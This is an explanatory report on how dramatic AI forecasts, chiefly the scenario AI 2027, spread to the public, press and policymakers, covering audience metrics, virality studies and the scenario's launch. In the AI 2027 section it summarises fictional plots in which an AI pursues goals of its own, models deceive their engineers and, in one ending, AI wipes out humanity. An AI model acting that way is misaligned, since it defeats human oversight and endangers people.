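# How dramatic AI scenarios reach the public, the press and policymakers

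## AI scenarios, forecasts and the ways of measuring an audience

Researchers, journalists and heads of technology companies have published many accounts of where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading. A handful have reached millions of people, while the rest circulate mostly among specialists. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional company that builds AI far beyond human ability within a few years. A few weeks after it appeared, the small nonprofit behind it, the AI Futures Project, reported almost a million visitors to the story's website and 166,000 viewers for a single podcast interview (*AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*).

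Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic from outside, still ranked the site around 65,000th in the world in October 2025, half a year after publication. It ranked Epoch AI, an institute that publishes data on AI trends, around 123,000th, and METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, around 247,000th. These estimates are rough, but it is still odd that one story with a few supplements outranked the entire output of two research institutes.

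A *scenario* is a concrete account of one way the future could unfold, usually told as a sequence of dated events. In the late 2025 chapter of AI 2027, for instance, a fictional company builds the biggest data centres ever built. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented the story as one of many possible futures and wrote two endings for it. They had good reason to, because every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a plot has ten turns, and each is 80% likely given the turns before it, the complete plot has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening.

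A *forecast* is a statement of how probable an event is, or of the range in which a quantity or date will fall. For example, the AI Futures Project predicted that only 4% of people in Gallup's 2027 poll would name AI as the most important problem facing the country. A bet puts money on a forecast. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, staked $800 against the Project's $100 that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than an older scenario by Kokotajlo. At those odds, the bet made sense for him only if he was at least 89% sure of winning.

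A *conditional claim* states that something will happen if certain other things happen first, such as "If AI systems take over AI research, progress will speed up tenfold." A person can be very confident of such a claim and still doubt the outcome. For example, someone who sees a 10% chance that AI systems take over AI research, and a 90% chance of a tenfold speedup if they do, gives both a 9% chance of happening.

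A scenario can differ from its writers' own forecast. One reader of AI 2027 wrote an alternative story in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay advanced AI into the next decade. The AI Futures Project replied that this could well happen and, for illustration, gave each shock a 30% chance. A story that follows the most likely course will leave out all three, since each is less likely than not. But if the three are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. This is partly why the authors' median dates were somewhat later than 2027, their single most likely year.

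A scenario is *dramatic* if it has a plot and a sharp, high-stakes turn, whether catastrophic or utopian. Work is *sober* if it reports probabilities, ranges or evidence without a plot. Both terms describe form and tone, not accuracy. Sober work can have grave content. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38% and 51% of the researchers who answered, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A story can also contain accurate forecasts. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario got many things wrong, but his team says it foresaw export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The form can also change without any change in the underlying beliefs. Kokotajlo and colleagues worked out the content of AI 2027, and the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to be engaging.

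### What the usual figures count

*Reach* is the number of people who encounter a text in any form, including headlines, clips and summaries. Nobody measures it directly. Websites, platforms and bookshops keep counts for their own purposes, and people quote those counts as if they were audience sizes.

Website audiences are usually measured in visits. Google's Analytics help page *Session* defines a visit as a session that starts when someone opens a page and ends, by default, after 30 minutes without activity. A person who reads half of a long text before lunch and the rest afterwards makes two visits. Google calls a session "engaged" if it lasts longer than ten seconds, includes a second page view or triggers an event the site's owner has marked as important, so someone who gives up on an hour-long text after 11 seconds still counts as engaged. Visits also leave out people who got the text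 some other way, such as through the PDF, audio recording or video of AI 2027.

Time on the page is a better guide. Chartbeat reported in *Global audience insights from the second quarter of 2026* that engaged time averaged 26 seconds across the publishers that use its analytics, enough to read about 100 words at an ordinary speed. Similarweb estimated that visits to the AI 2027 site in October 2025 lasted much longer, an average of 2 minutes 45 seconds, but the scenario is more than 70 pages long.

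An average visit of 2 minutes 45 seconds is compatible with very different audiences. Every visitor may have stayed that long, or 95 in 100 may have left at once while the other five stayed for 55 minutes. If a full reading takes an hour, the average means that at most 4.6% of those visits can have been full readings in one sitting, even if every other visitor left immediately. The first wave of readers had left by October, so the share in April may have been different.

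According to *About view counts*, X (formerly Twitter) counts a view whenever a logged-in person sees a post, whether in the feed, in search results or on a profile. Authors' views of their own posts count, and a person who sees a post on a laptop and then on a phone adds two views. X defines impressions similarly for software developers, as the number of times a post appeared on a screen, including repeats. Someone who scrolls past a long essay therefore adds as much to the count as someone who reads it all. The count can also understate how often a post was displayed, because X excludes displays of posts embedded in articles on other websites.

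People often share links without opening them, so share counts may be weak evidence of readership even though sharing takes a deliberate act. The research on this is old and concerns news in general. Fortune (2016) reported that researchers at Microsoft and Columbia University studied 2.8 million Twitter shares over one month and found that nobody clicked on 59% of the links. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 and found that people had not opened around 75% of the links they forwarded before forwarding them. This was more common with extreme political content and content that matched their own politics.

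Readers need to know the date of a YouTube view count because YouTube changed its definition of a view on 24 August 2026. It now counts a view from the first frame of any video, including one that plays automatically when a cursor rests on its thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). Under the old definition, which YouTube keeps as the "engaged view", a person had to click on the video or watch past the first few seconds. YouTube made a similar change for Shorts, its brief vertical videos, in March 2025. A 2025 view count for a long interview is therefore not comparable with one from late 2026, and the total for an older video that still draws viewers now mixes both definitions.

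In *YouTube Changes How It Counts Views On Long-Form & Live*, Search Engine Journal expected public view counts to rise and noted that ordinary viewers cannot see the engaged figure. According to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, the public total includes certain views from advertising, though YouTube tries to discard junk views, such as those from one person streaming a video in several windows.

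Watch hours and the average share watched are closer measures of attention. A 30-minute video with a million views and 100,000 watch hours was played for an average of six minutes per view, or 20% of its length. Like time on a page, this average doesn't show how viewing time was distributed. One viewer in five may have finished the video while the rest left almost immediately, or everyone may have stopped after six minutes. A curve of how many people were still watching at each point would show which happened, but outsiders rarely see one unless the channel's owner publishes it. Watch time can also include time when the video was playing in an empty room.

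A book's audience can be measured by copies sold or by its place on bestseller lists. Buying a book is a much bigger commitment than viewing something online, but many people never open the books they buy, and sales figures leave out library loans and borrowed copies. A place on a bestseller list is even less informative. The New York Times ranks books by the unit sales that shops report to it confidentially each week, but it doesn't publish the sales figures. Because the ranking is weekly, a book that sells quickly for one week can outrank one that sells far more copies over two years.

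Authors also try to game the list. Horowitz-Ghazi (2026) reported for American public radio, in *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists*, that politicians, ministers and business leaders have arranged bulk purchases of their own books, and that since 1995 the New York Times has printed a small dagger beside titles where it detects this. Patrick Healy, the newspaper's standards editor, acknowledged the gaming but said his colleagues analyse data covering most of the country's book sales to find the real demand.

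### Being shown a text, reading it, believing it, acting on it

All of these figures measure early steps in persuasion, which the psychologist William McGuire described as a series that begins with exposure to a message, runs through attention and understanding, and ends in a change of behaviour. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* (Huhman, Heitzler and Wong, 2004) explains that the planners of an American campaign to get children exercising used his model to keep their expectations realistic, because some of the audience drops out at each step and a campaign therefore needs very high exposure to have any measurable effect on a population. A person can also understand a scenario perfectly and still reject it. A more recent summary of the model, in *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies*, separates receiving a message from yielding to it.

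Some invented numbers show how fast an audience can shrink. Suppose that X displays posts about a scenario 10 million times:

| Stage | Share of the stage before | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | – | 10,000,000 |
| Opened the text | 5% | 500,000 |
| Finished it | 20% | 100,000 |
| Came to believe its main claim | 10% | 10,000 |
| Did something about it | 1% | 100 |

The 10 million displays have produced 100,000 full readings. They may also represent fewer than 10 million people. If each person saw the posts four times on average, 2.5 million people saw them. Suppose an institute emails a sober report to 50,000 subscribers, 40% open it, and half of those finish it, which makes 10,000 full readings. The scenario's audience is 200 times as large as the report's when measured by displays, but only ten times as large when measured by full readings.

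Real audiences are less orderly than the table suggests. Some people believe a claim after seeing only the headline, and others act on a text without believing it, for instance because their boss believes it. Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018) noted that campaigns commonly rely on models of this kind but that researchers have rarely tested them. Their paper, *From awareness to behaviour*, evaluated an Australian campaign on overweight and obesity.

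Belief has to be measured separately, normally by surveying people before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports such a survey from a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that advanced AI would wipe out humanity. The survey matched the before and after answers of 89 people. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. After the event, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development went on unimpeded, was 70%.

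The result is weak evidence about the general public, because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the topic and Soares co-wrote the book. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a study of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, raises a wider problem with studies of persuasion. Researchers generally put the message in front of their participants, so they never learn whether anyone would have picked it up unprompted. Claims about how many people a message reaches and how strongly it persuades them therefore need separate evidence.

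### Amplification and uptake

*Amplification* is any increase in a text's reach caused by someone other than its authors. Platforms amplify when their software recommends a post or video to people who never looked for it. Journalists, podcast hosts, newsletter writers and YouTubers amplify a text by retelling it, and celebrities and well-known scientists do so by recommending it. An amplifier need not vouch for the content. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, recommended AI 2027 as worth reading but said that nobody has a crystal ball. Critics and people who joke about a text also amplify it, because they introduce it to people who had not heard of it.

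Some measures of an audience also increase its size. The literary scholar Laura McGrath told Horowitz-Ghazi that a place on the bestseller list has a snowball effect, in which the label itself sells more copies. A high view count may similarly influence an editor deciding what to cover.

Officials can amplify a text, but they can also act on it. *Uptake* is the use of a text by someone with power to act, from a passing mention to a decision based on it. The usual evidence is a mention in an official record, such as a hearing transcript, a speech in parliament or a footnote in a government report. A mention proves that somebody referred to the text in an official setting, but not that the speaker had read it, because staff write many speeches. A simple tally of mentions also counts an official who ridicules a scenario the same way as one who relies on it. Official records can miss uptake too.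 A minister who changes her mind about a bill after reading a scenario and discussing it with an adviser may leave no trace of it in any transcript.

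## Why some texts spread and others do not

Most things people post online barely spread. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, traced about a billion postings of news stories, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter between July 2011 and July 2012. On average, every ten original postings led to only three reposts. About one original posting in 4,000 spread to at least 100 posters, and real hits were closer to one in a million.

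Whether a text spreads widely depends on how many people come across it and how they respond. Researchers have studied both, mostly using news, songs and health warnings, so applying their results to AI scenarios requires some care.

### Which headlines people click on

The best evidence about clicking comes from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 that grew very fast on headlines such as "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer". Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed the most promising ones to visitors and recorded how many people clicked on each. The site assigned the headlines at random and all of them led to the same story, so these tests isolate the effect of the headline.

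*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines that Upworthy displayed more than 205 million times. It counted positive and negative words using a standard word list. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

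Those are relative changes to a small click rate. The average headline drew clicks from 1.39% of the people who saw it, so if 100,000 people see one, about 1,390 click, and one more negative word adds about 32. Changing the angle could matter far more. In one test, a blunt headline about rape at work drew clicks from 0.92% of the people who saw it, while another headline for the same story, which appealed to support for the troops, drew 0.21%.

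Negative words express several emotions, which didn't all affect clicks in the same way. Before seeing the main data, Robertson and colleagues predicted in writing that words of fear, anger and sadness would all attract clicks, but only sadness words did. A headline with one standard deviation more sadness words had 0.7% higher odds of a click. The same increase lowered the odds by 0.7% for fear words and by 0.9% for joy words. Anger words had no detectable effect, though the data couldn't rule out a small one.

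The dictionary only detects words, so it can miss how readers feel. A headline can frighten people without using any word on the fear list, and a reader may click on "terrifying" out of amusement. Upworthy was also an unusual place to test this, since it marketed itself as a positive news site and its visitors had chosen it for that reason. Its headlines drew fewer clicks over the years, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that readers may have got used to the style. For anyone writing about AI policy, the most relevant finding may be that negative words increased clicks most in stories about government and the economy.

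### What people pass on

Sharing an article is more public than clicking on it. People know that what they share reflects on them, and they share only a small part of what they read.

For *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2011), Berger and Milkman recorded all 6,956 articles that appeared on the New York Times home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008. Their software also checked the newspaper's list of most-emailed articles every 15 minutes, and one article in five eventually made the list. Human raters who didn't know the hypotheses scored 2,566 of the articles for how much awe, anger, anxiety and sadness they evoked, and for how useful, interesting and surprising they were.

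Anger had the largest effect. An article one standard deviation above average on anger (roughly, more infuriating than five articles in six) was 34% more likely to make the list. That would raise an average article's chance from 20% to about 27%. The same increase in awe or practical usefulness raised the chance by 30%, in interest by 25%, in anxiety by 21% and in surprise by 14%. The same increase in sadness reduced it by 16%.

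Berger and Milkman explain this by arousal. Anger, anxiety and awe make people readier to act, while sadness makes them passive, and forwarding an article is an action. To test this, they gave 45 people either an infuriating or a mild account of an airline damaging a band's guitars. Readers of the infuriating version rated their willingness to share it at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for the mild one. They also felt more worked up, which statistically accounted for much of the difference. The experiment was very small and asked people what they would do instead of observing what they did.

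The newspaper data record real behaviour, but nobody assigned emotions to articles at random. Berger and Milkman controlled for each article's length, its author's fame and the time it spent in each part of the home page, but the articles may still have differed in other ways. They also collected the data during a financial crash. One article that scored high on anxiety reported the worst one-day fall in share prices for two decades, and people had obvious reasons to send that to their relatives.

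The two studies disagree about almost every emotion:

| One standard deviation more of | Clicks on Upworthy headlines | Chance of reaching the most-emailed list |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.7% | −16% |
| Fear or anxiety | −0.7% | +21% |
| Anger | No clear effect | +34% |
| Joy or a positive tone | −0.9% | +13% |

The sizes in the two columns are not comparable, because one is based on words in a headline and the other mostly on ratings of whole articles. But the direction reverses in three of the four rows. Robertson and colleagues think privacy may explain such differences, since people can click in private on whatever they want to look at, but share what they want others to see them looking at. If that is right, a frightening scenario could get few clicks as a link in a feed and still be shared often by people who have read it and want to warn their friends. This explanation is only a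 guess, though, because the websites and the years also differed.

Researchers disagree about whether good or bad news spreads more in general. Berger and Milkman found that positive articles had an advantage. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the opposite. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, which is based on thousands of headline experiments, describes earlier work as supporting conflicting views about which kind of emotion appeals more.

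Novelty may matter as much as tone. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied about 126,000 stories that some three million people spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. They classified the stories as true or false using six fact-checking organisations, whose verdicts agreed in 95 to 98% of cases. After controlling for many other factors, they found that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. The most successful 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. Automated accounts spread true and false stories at the same rate, so the difference must have come from humans.

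Vosoughi and colleagues point to novelty as an explanation because the false stories were newer to the people who saw them. But they did not vary novelty while holding everything else fixed, and the false stories differed in other ways too. *The spread of true and false news online* reports that people replied to false stories with more fear, disgust and surprise, and to true stories with more anticipation, sadness, joy and trust. Any of these differences could have contributed.

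The study covers claims that fact-checkers could settle, and nobody can settle a scenario about 2027 when it comes out in 2025, so the study doesn't show that popular AI scenarios are probably false. The advantage of telling people something they haven't heard may carry over to these scenarios, though. A story with a new plot has this advantage almost by definition, while the latest edition of an annual survey usually doesn't.

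### How a warning changes as people retell it

A text that spreads by word of mouth also changes as it is passed on. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, tested this with triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute. The first participant in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with different views of the chemical, then discussed it with a second participant, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers ran 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each.

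Facts disappeared quickly. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. The second speaker repeated 13 of them, and only three reached the end, all distorted. Participants also introduced seven new pieces along the way, two of which survived. Although all the chains started from the same six articles, one ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

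As people passed the message along the chain, both reassuring and alarming statements became rarer, but the reassuring ones disappeared faster. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, about 24% of the alarming statements remained at the tenth position, compared with 11% of the reassuring ones. A message that began evenly balanced would have been more than two-thirds alarming by that point.

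Each person contributed a little to this. Participants who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts, and those who were less worried tended to do the opposite. Listeners then adjusted to what they heard. In the researchers' model, a listener's view moves part of the way towards the message:

new view = old view + *s* × (message − old view)

Both the view and the message are scored from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very dangerous), and *s* was about 0.45 in the experiment. Someone who starts at 0.5 and hears an account in which 80% of the judgments are alarming therefore moves to about 0.64. They then pass on a slightly more alarming account than they would have before.

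When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated long chains of people passing on a neutral message, it turned into a warning if the people were already worried and into reassurance if they were unconcerned. The real participants started out fairly worried, at about 0.65 on average when asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics, which may be why the warnings survived better. An AI scenario could likewise become scarier as worried readers retell it and sillier as sceptics do.

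The experiment shows little about how far a message travels, because participants had to talk to the next person whether or not they found triclosan interesting. They also couldn't go back to the articles, whereas someone who hears about a scenario online can, in principle, look up the original.

It does test part of an older theory, the *social amplification of risk framework*, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988. "Amplification" in this theory means an increase in how dangerous people think something is and how strongly they react, which is different from an increase in a text's reach. An invented example shows the steps:

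1. A laboratory finds traces of a pesticide in apples.
2. Scientists, journalists, campaigners and neighbours pass the news on. The framework calls them "amplification stations", because each repeats only some of the information and adds a slant.
3. People interpret what reaches them in the light of what they already believe and whom they trust. Some stop buying apples.
4. Their reactions have effects of their own. Growers lose money, a minister promises a ban and shoppers begin to suspect pears. These events make news in turn, and the process starts again.

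The stations can also play a danger down, in which case the public underreacts. One weakness of the framework is that it can explain almost any outcome after the fact, including both panic and indifference. Moussaïd and colleagues, whose own experiment covers only the second and third steps, note that risk researchers widely take the framework's general outlook for granted but have done little to test it.

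Critics also object to the word "amplification" because it implies that there is a correct level of concern and that the public has departed from it. Toxicologists can at least estimate that level for a well-studied chemical. Experts on advanced AI disagree too much to provide a similar estimate, so comparing public concern with expert opinion cannot show whether a popular scenario has made people too worried or brought them closer to the right level of worry.

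### Big launches and long chains

A text can spread by *broadcast*, where one large source reaches many people at once, or by *chain sharing*, where people pass it on to one another over many steps. A steep rise in readers looks much the same either way, although people usually picture chain sharing when they say that something "went viral". To tell the two apart, a researcher has to reconstruct who got the text from whom.

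Goel and colleagues did this on Twitter, then calculated the average number of sharing steps between pairs of people who had posted the same item. If everyone takes an item directly from one celebrity, any two of them are two steps apart, so the average stays at about 2 however large the audience gets. If 100 people pass an item along, each to the next, the average is about 34.

Most popular items were much closer to the celebrity case. Even pictures and videos with 10,000 reposts or more had a median below 3. Petitions, which seldom had a big account behind them, reached 7 or 8, and the largest news stories were below 8. An item's popularity was also a poor guide to how it had spread, with a correlation of essentially zero for pictures and videos and only 0.2 for news. Goel and colleagues concluded that popularity depends largely on the size of the biggest single broadcast.

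Their data come only from Twitter, at a time when it showed people posts from the accounts they followed in chronological order, and don't include emails or conversations. But the general pattern is not limited to Twitter. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, Goldstein, Watts and Goel (2012) had already found very similar patterns in seven online settings, including games and communication platforms.

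A little arithmetic shows how launches and sharing work together. Suppose that a text starts with *S* readers and that each reader brings in *r* new ones on average. The first readers bring in *S* × *r* more, those bring in *S* × *r*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total comes to

*S* + *Sr* + *Sr*² + … = *S* / (1 − *r*)

For a launch audience of 100,000, this gives:

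| New readers per reader (*r*) | Total readers | Readers gained through sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.5 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 0.95 | 2,000,000 | 1,900,000 |

Doubling the launch audience doubles the total in every row, but the value of making a text more shareable depends on how shareable it already is. Raising *r* by 0.05 adds only 11% to the total if *r* was 0.5, but doubles it if *r* was 0.9. An author with an ordinary text should therefore focus mainly on the launch, while one whose text is already widely shared can gain a lot from a slightly better title or a shorter version.

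A text with a higher *r* also takes longer to reach most of its eventual readers. At *r* = 0.5, it has reached more than 90% of them after three rounds of sharing following the launch. At *r* = 0.9, this takes 21 rounds, or three weeks if a round lasts a day. A text that gains most of its readers within two days has probably had a big launch or a very large amplifier.

If *r* is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies and the audience keeps growing until there are no new people left to reach. This seems to be rare. Goel and colleagues' average of three reposters for every ten original posters corresponds to an *r* of about 0.23. Their simulation of spread on an artificial network best matched the frequency and shape of large cascades when *r* was about 0.5. Both figures count people who post an item, and a single poster can have thousands of readers, so neither can be applied directly to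 the table. They still suggest that an *r* of 0.9 would be exceptional.

A text can become a huge hit even if *r* is only 0.5. In the simulation, a few people had vastly more followers than everyone else, and an item took off when it happened to reach one of them. Reaching such an amplifier works like a second launch. Suppose a text with *r* = 0.5 starts with 100,000 readers and is heading for 200,000 when a podcast host recommends it and 400,000 listeners open it. Those listeners and the people reached through them add 800,000 readers. The total is a million, the same as for a text with *r* = 0.9 that starts with 100,000 readers and has no host.

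A text can reach a large audience because it appealed to a few people with large followings, so its reach doesn't prove that ordinary readers found it compelling. Those few people may have different concerns from the average reader, such as whether they know the author, whether the topic suits their programme or whether a rival has already covered it.

### Luck, early popularity and ranked feeds

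Sometimes a text spreads because of luck. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment in which the same songs competed for downloads several times from the same starting point, which is impossible with real books or essays. The researchers built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

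All songs started with zero downloads in every world, but the charts came out differently. They should have been nearly the same if success depended only on the songs and the participants' tastes. A song's popularity varied more between the worlds than between groups of people who chose independently. When people could see the download counts, popular songs also became more popular and unpopular songs less popular.

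Quality still affected a song's success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by how well a song did among people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The researchers thought that social influence would be stronger outside the laboratory, where reviews, advertising and media attention add to it. However, choosing a song is a far smaller commitment than reading a long report, and people may rely less on others' choices when they know a subject well.

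We can't rerun history to see whether a popular scenario would have failed in other circumstances, so we can easily credit its success to whatever features it had. If it had a precise date in its title and a frightening ending, these look like the cause, even if ten other scenarios had both and nobody read them. To find out whether drama helps a scenario spread, one would have to count the dramatic scenarios that failed as well.

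The layout of the website mattered too. Salganik and colleagues arranged the songs randomly in their first experiment, but in the second they listed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Success became more unequal and less predictable. A small early lead put a song where more people would see it, which brought in more downloads and kept it there.

Feeds that rank posts by engagement contain a similar loop. The platform's software estimates which posts a user is likely to click on, watch, like or reply to, and puts those first. Early reactions inform the estimate, so a post that does well in its first hour can get a much larger audience in its second. Unlike the song charts, which were the same for everyone in a given world, feeds are personal, and they can push down a post that people click on and immediately leave.

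The content such a feed promotes depends on which reactions the platform rewards. Going by the table of emotions above, a feed that counted only clicks would slightly favour sad headlines over fearful ones, and a feed that counted only shares would do the opposite. Platforms also change their rules. Robertson and colleagues mention that Facebook introduced new policies for its algorithm in response to Upworthy's methods. A style that spreads well one year can therefore do badly the next, even if readers' tastes stay the same.

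### Does fear sell?

The evidence is mixed for the common explanation that frightening AI scenarios succeed because fear sells. In the newspaper data, anxiety made an article more likely to reach the most-emailed list, but anger, awe, interest and practical usefulness all had larger effects. In the Upworthy experiments, which are the stronger evidence about cause and effect, words of fear reduced clicks on headlines.

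Experiments on warnings support the idea even less. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* describes a game in which a "disaster" might strike and players could send their neighbours a "safe" or a "danger" signal. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when a disaster was coming. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* reports a similar game with several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further in the first round, but true warnings spread further after that. Perhaps people pass on warnings more readily once they have experienced the danger, and few readers of AI scenarios have experienced the catastrophes described in them.

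Frightened people may not be good at spreading alarm either. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reused the triclosan articles and had each participant write a message about the chemical to someone else. Stress weakened the amplification. Laboratory stress is not the same as fear of AI, but the result counts against the idea that more distress always leads people to pass on more alarm.

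Findings about headlines apply most directly to scenarios when people see a scenario as a headline, as they do when someone posts a link to it or a newspaper covers it. These findings are little help in predicting whether anyone will read 70 pages, because clicking takes only a second and the Upworthy data don't cover what people do afterward. Many people also share links without opening them, so a good headline can get a scenario a lot of shares but few readers.

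Berger and Milkman's results are more relevant to long scenarios, because their raters judged articles and not only headlines. Longer articles were more likely to reach the most-emailed list, even after accounting for the emotions they evoked. But the average article in the sample had only about 1,000 words, and the trend may well reverse before texts get long enough to take an hour to read.

Unlike a headline, a long scenario can make readers care about what happens next, give them a date to argue about and leave them with an explanation to repeat to friends. It may also inspire awe as well as fear. Berger and Milkman describe awe as a response to things that open the mind to possibilities people hadn't considered, a description that fits a story about superintelligence whether it ends in extinction or abundance. If people share such stories because of awe, a utopian scenario should spread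 about as well as a catastrophic one.

None of these experiments gave people frightening and calm versions of the same long scenario and counted how many passed each one on. Comparing famous scenarios with obscure forecasts is a poor substitute, because the famous ones tend to differ in many other ways, including the plot, the authors' fame, the quality of the prose and the size of the launch. Any of these could explain why they spread further, even if fear had no effect.

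## How AI 2027 reached millions of people

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. The story begins with AI assistants that can order a burrito but often bungle harder tasks. By early 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has AI systems that write code well enough to speed up AI research, and China steals the best of them. Both countries cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind, and research accelerates until AI systems far exceed human abilities around the end of 2027. OpenBrain discovers that its latest system is pursuing goals of its own, and the story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pulls back and builds systems it can control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race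 ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

### Before publication

The team began work in the summer of 2024 and wrote the story one period at a time. They scrapped the first complete version and started again. From 2027 on, it became very hard to guess what governments and companies would do, so they ran role-playing exercises and used ideas from them in the story. Kokotajlo described one exercise to the writer Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. The players had their AIs build reliable lie detectors, which made a treaty with China enforceable but also exposed disloyal officials and led to a coup.

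In the largest round of review, at the end of December 2024, more than 100 people commented on a draft. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, hundreds of people reviewed the text over the whole project. The page lists nearly 80 of them, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI.

The team wanted these reviews to improve the forecast, but the reviews also let dozens of well-connected people read the text before the public did. Bengio's recommendation appears on the scenario's front page. Steve Newman, another reviewer, published a critique soon after the launch, and the team answered it by endorsing a reply from a third reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt. Part of the early public debate therefore continued discussions that had begun during the review.

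Scott Alexander rewrote the text in several passes in early 2025 while the others worked through the comments. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, designed a dedicated website for the scenario. The AI Futures Project pointed out in its launch announcement that a panel of charts beside the story updates as the reader scrolls.

Kokotajlo estimated that AI 2027 took five people working full-time for more than half a year, or over 30 person-months. His 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had taken about half his time for two months, or about one person-month.

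### The launch

The press knew about AI 2027 before the public did. A New York Times photographer took pictures of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland at their Berkeley office on 27 March, a week before publication. The Malaysian daily The Star reprinted the newspaper's column on 4 April as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The column opened with scenes from the scenario, in which Chinese spies steal AI secrets and engineers discover that their models have begun to deceive them, so its readers got some of the drama without reading AI 2027 itself.

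Alexander announced the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his widely read blog, Astral Codex Ten. He also joined Kokotajlo for a long interview with Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster popular with people who work in AI. Alexander said he didn't usually do podcasts but hoped his "celebrity" would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. He compared himself to a Hollywood actor sitting beside an expert on famine.

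Over the following weeks the team appeared on programmes with very different audiences. Kokotajlo went on Hard Fork, the New York Times' technology podcast, and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. He and Lifland also discussed the scenario on a podcast about law and national security, in an episode released on 15 April. The episode's announcement, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), already mentioned how much attention the report had attracted. The statistician Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova discussed the scenario on their own podcast without anyone from the team. In mid-May the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published a long conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025).

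In the first weeks, the site had almost a million visitors and the Patel interview had 166,000 views, which suggests that no single appearance was responsible for the traffic. Even if everyone who watched the interview had visited the site, they would have made up only about one visitor in six. The true share could be higher, because the 166,000 excludes people who listened to the audio version. But the visitors seem to have come from several medium-sized broadcasts in quick succession, plus an unknown amount of sharing between readers.

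AI 2027 also offered readers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Participation fell steeply as the task got harder. Kokotajlo and colleagues received a pile of offers to bet, and a YouTuber's page-by-page recap drew 575 comments. But only about 15 people submitted scenarios, roughly one for every 65,000 early visitors, and Kokotajlo told Sun that most were of very low quality.

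### Reception inside AI companies

Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI until 2024, when he left in a public dispute. Within weeks of AI 2027's publication, members of his team gave talks at OpenAI, Harvard and the Federation of American Scientists. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also taken part in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out what happens after April 2027 in the scenario. Their participation shows interest in the scenario, but they may still think it implausible.

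Kokotajlo told Sun it is an "open secret" that many people at AI companies expect something more or less like AI 2027, and that they are too busy making it happen to write about it. He has worked among these people and is better placed to know than most outsiders. But he gave no numbers, and employees who share his expectations are presumably more likely to come to his talks and tell him so. A survey of staff at these companies would be much better evidence.

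He also worries that companies could include the scenario in presentations to investors to raise money and go faster, or cite its account of a race with China to justify spending less effort on safety. He told Sun that this keeps him up at night "a bit", though he thinks they would find some other justification if AI 2027 didn't exist. He gave no example of a company doing either.

### A second wave on YouTube

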